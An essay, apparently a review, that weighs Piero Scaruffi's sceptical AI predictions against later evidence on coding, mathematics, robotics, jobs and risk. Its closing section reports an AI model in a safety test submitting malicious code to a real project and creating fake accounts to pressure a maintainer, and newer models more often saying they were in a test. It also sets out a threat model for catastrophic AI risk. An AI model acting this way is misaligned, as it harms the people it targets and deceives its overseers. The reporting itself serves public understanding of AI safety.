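Scaruffi's claims about software have fared just as badly. In 2013 he wrote that no software could write other software and that no machine was remotely close to fixing a software bug, and he kept both statements in 2018. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez et al., 2023) tested language models on 2,294 real problems from open-source projects, and the best model solved about 2%. By late 2025 the best models solved about 80% of a 500-problem subset.

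The quality of AI-written code seems to be holding up too. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the firm did not later reverse a larger share of them. The effect on finished products is smaller. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

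### Mathematics and original work

In 2013 Scaruffi wrote that humans had proved the undecidability theorems of the 1930s but machines could not. These theorems show that no algorithm can answer every question of certain kinds. His argument confuses what a single algorithm can decide with what a machine can prove. Boyer and Moore's program had already proved Turing's version of the theorem, with their guidance, in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, published in 1984.

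By 2016 Scaruffi was arguing more generally that deep learning can learn only what humans have already done, because it needs many examples. If neural networks ever learned everything that people had done, progress would stop. He granted that random variation might lead a network to something new, but he thought it would lack the knowledge of the world needed to identify which novelties were useful.

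The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows that the first part of this is wrong. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026, as Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). No human had proved the conjecture before, so Claude could not have copied the proof from its training data.

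Scaruffi's point about judgment partly holds, because Alpöge guided the approach and the problem was already known to be important. But the human contribution shrank as the work went on. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Tests on less tidy work support Scaruffi better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick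 out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work.

This is close to the weakness Scaruffi described, and it shows that benchmark scores can overstate how useful a model is. It gives much weaker support to his timeframe of 200,000 years for human-level work, because two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center and the average was 82%.

### Novels, HAL and football

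Scaruffi guessed in 2013 that machines capable of reading a novel might arrive in 50 or 100 years, but it took only ten. In *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023), Anthropic describes giving a Claude model the full text of *The Great Gatsby* with one line changed, which the model found in 22 seconds. This is evidence that the model could process a whole novel, but not that it understood it. Scaruffi had also asked whether a machine's reading would be the same as his. When he reads, he finds analogies with other books, gets ideas for his own writing and sends the text to a friend. Language models can do the first two on request, but whether they get anything out of a novel for themselves is a separate question about consciousness.

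In the 2018 text Scaruffi also predicted that 2027 would pass without a machine even remotely capable of what HAL 9000 does in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL converses, plays chess, reads lips and runs a spaceship. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and *Lip Reading Sentences in the Wild* (Chung et al., 2016) had reported a network that read lips better than a professional. Language models can now converse. Nobody has put one in sole charge of a crewed spaceship, but the claim that no machine would be even remotely capable of what HAL does was already wrong before 2027 began.

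Scaruffi's scepticism has held up best on robots, though his timeline probably has not. He called 3450 a realistic year for an android that plays decent football. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja et al., 2024) describes small humanoid robots trained in simulation to play one against one. They learned to turn, kick and get up after a fall, and they walked 181% faster than with a hand-written program. In June 2025, teams of three humanoids played a match in Beijing without human control. The robots often fell over, and staff carried some of them off on stretchers. This was not decent football, but it was a lot of progress in twelve years towards a goal that Scaruffi expected to take more than 1,400.

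Household robots are also well behind the predictions. In 2016 Scaruffi compared them with earlier inventions. Americans owned 25 million cars 47 years after the first one appeared in 1886. Shakey, the first mobile general-purpose robot, dates from 1969, and 47 years later almost nobody owned such a robot.

Ten years later, such machines are only starting to reach the market. The robotics company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, in October 2025. When Joanna Stern tested it for the *Wall Street Journal* that month, it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher while a human operator controlled it remotely.

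### What Scaruffi changed in 2023

Five months after the launch of ChatGPT, Scaruffi gave up much of his case about the mind. He wrote in *Generative A.I. in Context* (2023), the slides for a three-part lecture, that "We cloned the human mind, but not the human body". He also wrote that a program that simply predicts the next word can produce sentences that match and surpass human performance, so perhaps a mind "is not such a special thing". He wondered whether this was a Copernican revolution.

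He also changed his mind about the method. In 2016 his gut feeling was that researchers had given up too quickly on the older approach, which represented knowledge as symbols and rules. In 2023 Scaruffi wrote that the new method works, while the AI of his own generation "remains an unrealized utopia". He described the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, as a general-purpose architecture that can learn to solve many kinds of problem. In doing so, he largely withdrew his complaint that each network can do only one thing. He kept some sympathy for older methods, and pointed out that a program using logic techniques from 1990 had beaten eight world champions at bridge in 2022.

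The rest of his position changed less. He still attributed the advance to bigger data and faster computers and still called robotics disappointing, though he now considered the body "the really difficult problem". He listed writing software among the new abilities of computers but dismissed most claims about AI coding as hype, because the code did not work without significant human changes. The same slides quote a 2023 forecast by Thomas Dohmke, then head of GitHub, that AI would write 80% of source code within five years. At Anthropic, Claude was writing that share of the code about three years after the forecast.

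Scaruffi also thought that ChatGPT failed the Turing test, because humans are very opinionated and its makers had trained it not to express opinions. He suggested trying a version that was free to argue. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) tried something similar by telling GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona. Judges who chatted with the model and a real person at the same time picked the model as the human 73% of the time.

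The main limit Scaruffi still sees is that such systems are "at best" equal to humans because, he says, they learn from humans and so inherit human weaknesses. This is plausible for a model that only imitates text, but AlphaGo Zero had already surpassed people in 2017 by learning from the results of its own games. Developers now train language models in a similar way on problems whose answers a computer can check. Learning from people therefore does not limit a system to human ability, at least in fields where a program can check for success.

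Scaruffi proposed a "Moore's Law for Language Models", with the number of parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in a network) doubling every four to six months. His own figures rise from 100 million in 2018 to 540 billion in 2022, or one doubling about every four months. But growth in those figures nearly stopped at the end, from 530 billion in late 2021 to 540 billion the next year. Models still kept improving, partly through better methods.

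The slides leave open where this new law would lead and do not mention the Singularity. They are his latest known statement on machine intelligence, so it is unclear whether he would still call the models of 2026 "at best" equal to humans.

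## The Singularity as religion, and the dangers Scaruffi sees instead

Scaruffi thinks religion explains why so many technically minded people believe in the Singularity despite what he considers poor evidence.

### God in reverse

The idea opens the 2013 essay. People have always striven for the infinite, Scaruffi writes, and this once meant becoming one with a god. After Nietzsche declared God dead, the search moved to mathematics, where Bertrand Russell and David Hilbert hoped to make it easy to prove everything provable. The infinite became something that humans would build. (He credits the phrase "will to power" to Schopenhauer, but it is Nietzsche's.)

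By 2016 Scaruffi had developed this into a direct comparison between God and the Singularity. He describes both as superior intelligences that humans cannot understand, except that God made humans and humans will make the Singularity. Both offer hope of immortality, and he compares the public's mixture of hope and fear to the way believers once received news of the Messiah. One difference he notes is that nobody expects the machines to reward the good and punish the wicked. Optimists expect them to make everybody immortal, and pessimists expect them to kill everybody. On the page for the expanded edition, Scaruffi calls the Singularity "obviously a new form of religion" and sees nothing wrong with that, provided people don't mistake it for science.

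Scaruffi draws on Robert Geraci's book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), which argues that Moravec and Kurzweil follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In their version, the mortal body and the limited mind replace evil, and eternal life in cyberspace replaces paradise. Scaruffi also suggests that the year 2000 and the failed doomsday predictions of 2011 and 2012 prepared the American public for a technological version of the same story. The dates don't fit well, because by his own account a magazine devoted to overcoming death through technology was already in print in 1988, and Kurzweil's first book on intelligent machines came out in 1990.

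The larger problem is that explaining why people hold a belief does not show that the belief is false. Scaruffi's own chapter mentions that Isaac Newton wrote about the prophecies of Daniel, and nobody counts that against the law of gravity. Even if a longing for immortality led Kurzweil to his charts, we would still need data on computing to tell whether it became cheaper at the rate he gives. The resemblance to religion therefore can't show that the Singularity is false, so Scaruffi's case against it depends on his other arguments.

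It does give readers a reason to check the forecasters' dates for wishful thinking. The futurist who renamed himself FM-2030 predicted that people would be ageless by 2030, when he would have turned 100. He died of pancreatic cancer in 2000. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, his date for the Singularity. But this suspicion applies to forecasts of immortality, not to I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines, which includes no claim about eternal life. Scaruffi's complaint that Singularity believers deny that everything has an ending also applies only to the forecasts of immortality.

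Kurzweil answered the comparison to religion in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He granted apparent similarities but said he had started studying technology trends to time his own inventions, not to find a substitute faith. Giulio Prisco, an Italian physicist whom Scaruffi discusses, embraced the comparison. In 2010 he founded the Turing Church, whose manifesto promises to "find Gods, build Gods, become Gods" and to resurrect the dead with advanced science. So the comparison is not just an insult from critics, but Prisco's religion is an addition to the technological forecast, which one can accept without joining his church.

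In his conclusion, Scaruffi also attributes much of today's "exponential progress" to the retreat of religious institutions, which used to resist science. Progress then weakens religion further, which allows more progress. This claim is hard to reconcile with his history of progress, because it describes a self-reinforcing loop of the kind he usually doubts and gives a reason why progress might be faster now than in the past.

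### Stupid machines and trusting people

Scaruffi is "not so much afraid of machine intelligence as of human gullibility". He fears "incredibly stupid machines" and people who trust them too much. He tells of friends on hiking trips who insist on using a navigation app even when someone in the car knows the road, and who defend the app after it takes them to the wrong place. Users forgive the app, though a person who gives bad directions once loses credibility for a long time. In June 2016 the Chinese search company Baidu carried a story about an Indian woman who had given birth to 11 babies. The story was a 2011 fabrication that Baidu's software had simply collected from the web.

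In his 2023 lecture slides, Scaruffi applies the same worry to chatbots. People treat a chatbot as an encyclopedia, but its makers trained it to speak, not to tell the truth. He adds that a well-written false sentence is more credible than a badly written true one.

A test before the 2026 US midterm elections supports him. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) reports that a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, had seven chatbots tested on the logistics of voting. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated, including one in ten from ChatGPT, one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in three from Claude. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft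 said it had improved Copilot's answers.

The test measured errors but not how many voters believed them, so it covers only half of Scaruffi's claim. Still, a Claude model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis the following month, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. Brilliance at one task is evidently a poor guide to reliability at another, and someone who has seen a model do brilliant work may well stop checking its other answers. Scaruffi expected this in 2016, when he wrote that people would trust software more as it became more "intelligent", while its bugs could do more harm.

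His best example of a stupid machine is a thermostat. He helps run evening events at a prestigious university in the San Francisco Bay Area, where fog makes summer evenings cold. The university's computers keep the air conditioning on for as long as people are at work, whatever the weather, so the audience brings sweaters and even winter coats. After months of asking different offices, a department head was still "not sure who else to contact about it".

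The machine in this story is working as designed. Somebody chose the rule of cooling the building while people are in it as a stand-in for keeping them comfortable. That rule serves its purpose on a hot afternoon but not on a foggy evening. The machine follows it anyway, and the people who notice the mistake can't correct it. Scaruffi thinks such machines exist to stop people from using common sense, but the designers may have just forgotten about the fog.

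Scaruffi presents this as a different danger from superintelligence, but it is close to one that many AI safety researchers worry about, in which a system pursues the objective it was given even though people want something else and can't change that objective. Making the thermostat more capable would not remove this fault. The thermostat is harmless mainly because it can only cool a room and can't resist the technician who eventually finds the right switch.

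In the chapter before the thermostat, Scaruffi comes closer to the position he attacks. He writes that people already cannot control machines that compute millions of times faster than a brain. In stock trading, for example, thousands of programs interact too quickly for anyone to step in. He expects governments to need something like speed limits for algorithms, enforced by faster algorithms. He therefore accepts half of his own definition of the Singularity, the loss of control, and denies only the loss of understanding, because people wrote the algorithms. That reason does not apply to language models, whose behavior comes from training. Scaruffi himself wrote "Nobody knows why it works so well" about them in his 2023 slides.

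### Vast algorithmic bureaucracies

In the chapters added in 2018, Scaruffi's argument is hardly about machines. He describes a vast algorithmic bureaucracy, an organization whose procedures are so detailed that a person inside it can only take the next permitted step. People could disobey an old-fashioned sign forbidding something, but an online form that accepts only certain entries leaves them no other option.

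Scaruffi tells of a tenant in one of the giant housing blocks that the Japanese government built during the boom of the 1960s. In 2000 the authorities found the man's skeleton. He had been dead for three years, during which his bank account had automatically received his pension and paid his bills. Every procedure had worked, and nobody missed him until the money ran out and someone came to collect.

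Scaruffi thinks it makes no difference whether computers or clerks carry out the procedure. He writes that a visa agency may invent an itinerary with fake hotel bookings and get the visa quickly, while an honest applicant who says the wrong thing is refused. Human officials make both decisions, and their job is to check whether the story fits the rules, not whether it is true. "Don't blame it on the machines", he concludes. A paper from CSET takes a related view. It treats markets, bureaucracies and machines as one family of artificial intelligences, because all three reduce reality to narrow inputs, such as prices or entries on a form, and look for patterns in them.

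Scaruffi argues that rules make people replaceable by AI. Societies train children to follow procedures instead of common sense, he says, so machines that lack common sense can take over adults' jobs. This extends his point about structured environments from roads and airports to human behavior.

Scaruffi supports all this with anecdotes and doesn't measure whether rules have multiplied or people have become less capable. He does acknowledge that rules have benefits. He finds immigration officers at US airports unnerving because nobody knows what they will ask, and he admits that citizens usually prefer a predictable procedure. Rules also protect people from officials who are prejudiced or want a bribe. He even hopes that robots programmed to be courteous will treat people better than bored employees do.

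It is also unclear whether better AI would make the problem worse. In 2013 Scaruffi wrote that people have to behave like machines around automation because the machines "are still so dumb". If so, smarter machines should help, and in 2023 he contrasted the phone menus of the 2010s ("Press 1 for English") with a new form of intelligence that speaks human language. But even a chatbot that fully understands an unusual case can't make an exception without the company's permission, and a receptionist is often in the same position.

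### Why he wants more AI

Despite these concerns, Scaruffi wants more AI and fears that intelligent machines "will not come soon enough". In a chapter called "Why I am not Afraid of A.I.", he says that without robots, people would have to clean up after nuclear accidents, remove landmines and work in dreadful conditions in mines. Populations are aging, and most old people won't be able to afford full-time human care. Rich societies also rely on poor people to collect the garbage and clean public bathrooms. If the world ends poverty within 50 years, as he hopes, it has 50 years to invent robots for those jobs.

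That fear is reasonable, but it is in tension with the rest of the book. Caring for a frail person in an ordinary home is the kind of unstructured physical work that he expects to be hardest for machines.

He also thinks that talk of the Singularity distracts people from climate change, epidemics and nuclear war. In 2016 he singled out coronaviruses as viruses that could be worse than earlier ones, and warned that the world might not be as lucky as it had been with SARS. Covid-19 appeared three and a half years later. He was less careful about the climate, writing that a world 3.8 degrees warmer than in 2016 was coming "for sure". The UN's 2025 estimate is well below that, at about 2.8 degrees over pre-industrial levels by 2100 under current policies.

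Even where Scaruffi is right about these dangers, they don't make the danger from AI smaller. They could make it more urgent to get AI right, since he says the world desperately needs machines that help solve such problems.

### Jobs

Scaruffi thinks most people fear losing their jobs much more than a robot uprising, and he called the fear of job losses "a wild exaggeration" too. He wrote in the 2016 preface that new machines have always created new and better-paid jobs, and that he saw no reason why this time should be different.

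In his 2023 slides, Scaruffi notes that farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, while the average salary rose almost fourfold, from $8,973 to $35,320 in constant dollars. He also cites the economist David Autor's finding that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. These figures refute the idea that automation must lead to mass unemployment. But *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2022), the source of the 60% figure, also found that automation had reduced the demand for labor more strongly in the previous four decades than in the four before, while the boost to demand from innovations that help workers had not grown to match.

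Farm workers who lost their jobs to tractors could move to factories and offices because tractors couldn't do that work. A machine that could do virtually all cognitive tasks could also do most of the new office jobs, so the historical record is a limited guide to its effects. Scaruffi's optimism about jobs therefore relies on his view that such a machine is very far away.

By 2023 Scaruffi had become less optimistic about some professions. He wrote that illustrators, designers and artists "WILL lose jobs" (his capitals), and compared the software engineer to the letter writer of a century ago. He expected new work for people who can describe a problem clearly to a machine. Under the heading "Revenge of the poor!", he also quoted a finding from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023) that people with university degrees are more exposed to language models than people without. The paper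 counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, so exposure can mean a lost job or a more productive one.

Scaruffi's list of jobs that machines won't take includes construction, waiting tables and plumbing. But Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, predicts in *The scientist that helped create AI says it's only 'a matter of time'* (Royle, 2025) that machines will eventually take every job, including plumbing. His prediction is an opinion, not labor-market data, but Scaruffi himself looked forward in 2016 to tiny robots that would crawl through household pipes and unclog them.

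So far the damage appears mainly at the start of careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. In Denmark, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed American workers since late 2022, but some signs that companies were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations.

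These findings fit Scaruffi's 2023 view better than his 2016 view. Mass unemployment has not arrived, and the people who seem to be losing out are young office workers. The studies offer little evidence on whether new and better-paid jobs will follow, and all three use data from before the models of late 2026.

### Catastrophic risk

When Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates warned in 2014 and 2015 that AI might endanger humanity, Scaruffi replied that he was not afraid because "we are not even remotely close to having truly intelligent machines". This argument is about timing, and his 2023 statement that "we cloned the human mind" weakens it considerably.

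Scaruffi gives a different answer in his slides of that year. He says language models can be dangerous "precisely because they are not intelligent" in the human sense, and because intelligent humans can manipulate them. He worries about disinformation from troll farms, about a few companies owning the main models and about chatbots' lack of morals. He mentions what he calls the extreme view, that the models have unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable abilities, but does not argue against it at length. The events of *Ex Machina*, a film in which a humanoid robot deceives its way out of captivity, can't happen, he says, because ChatGPT has no body.

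Most of these are real risks, and people who worry about catastrophe can agree with all of them. They disagree with Scaruffi about what a machine would need to be dangerous without a human manipulating it. The argument for catastrophic risk requires four things. The system must be able to cause large effects in the world. It must pursue a goal, trying another route when one fails. The goal must differ from what people want. People must be unable to stop the system in time, which is more likely if it treats their interference as another obstacle.

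That list does not include consciousness, common sense or an understanding of novels. A chess program has none of these, yet it finds a way around almost every defense a human can set up. It is safe because its goal concerns only a chessboard. The danger therefore depends mostly on how much machines can do and how persistently they do it, not on Scaruffi's question of whether they are truly intelligent.

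In April 2023 it was fair to describe ChatGPT as a program that mainly talked. Developers have since turned language models into agents, which use software tools to carry out long series of actions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that during a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

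The model did this without a body, acting on the outside world through code and messages and using the messages to try to influence a person. Ignorance does not seem to explain the attacks. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This seems to conflict with Scaruffi's view that these systems are dangerous because they lack human intelligence, which would suggest that understanding the situation better makes them safer.

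The incident is still far from a catastrophe. The institute ran the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so it shows what the model could do, not what it does for ordinary customers. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but they also said more often that they were in a test, which makes it hard to know how they would behave if they thought the situation was real.
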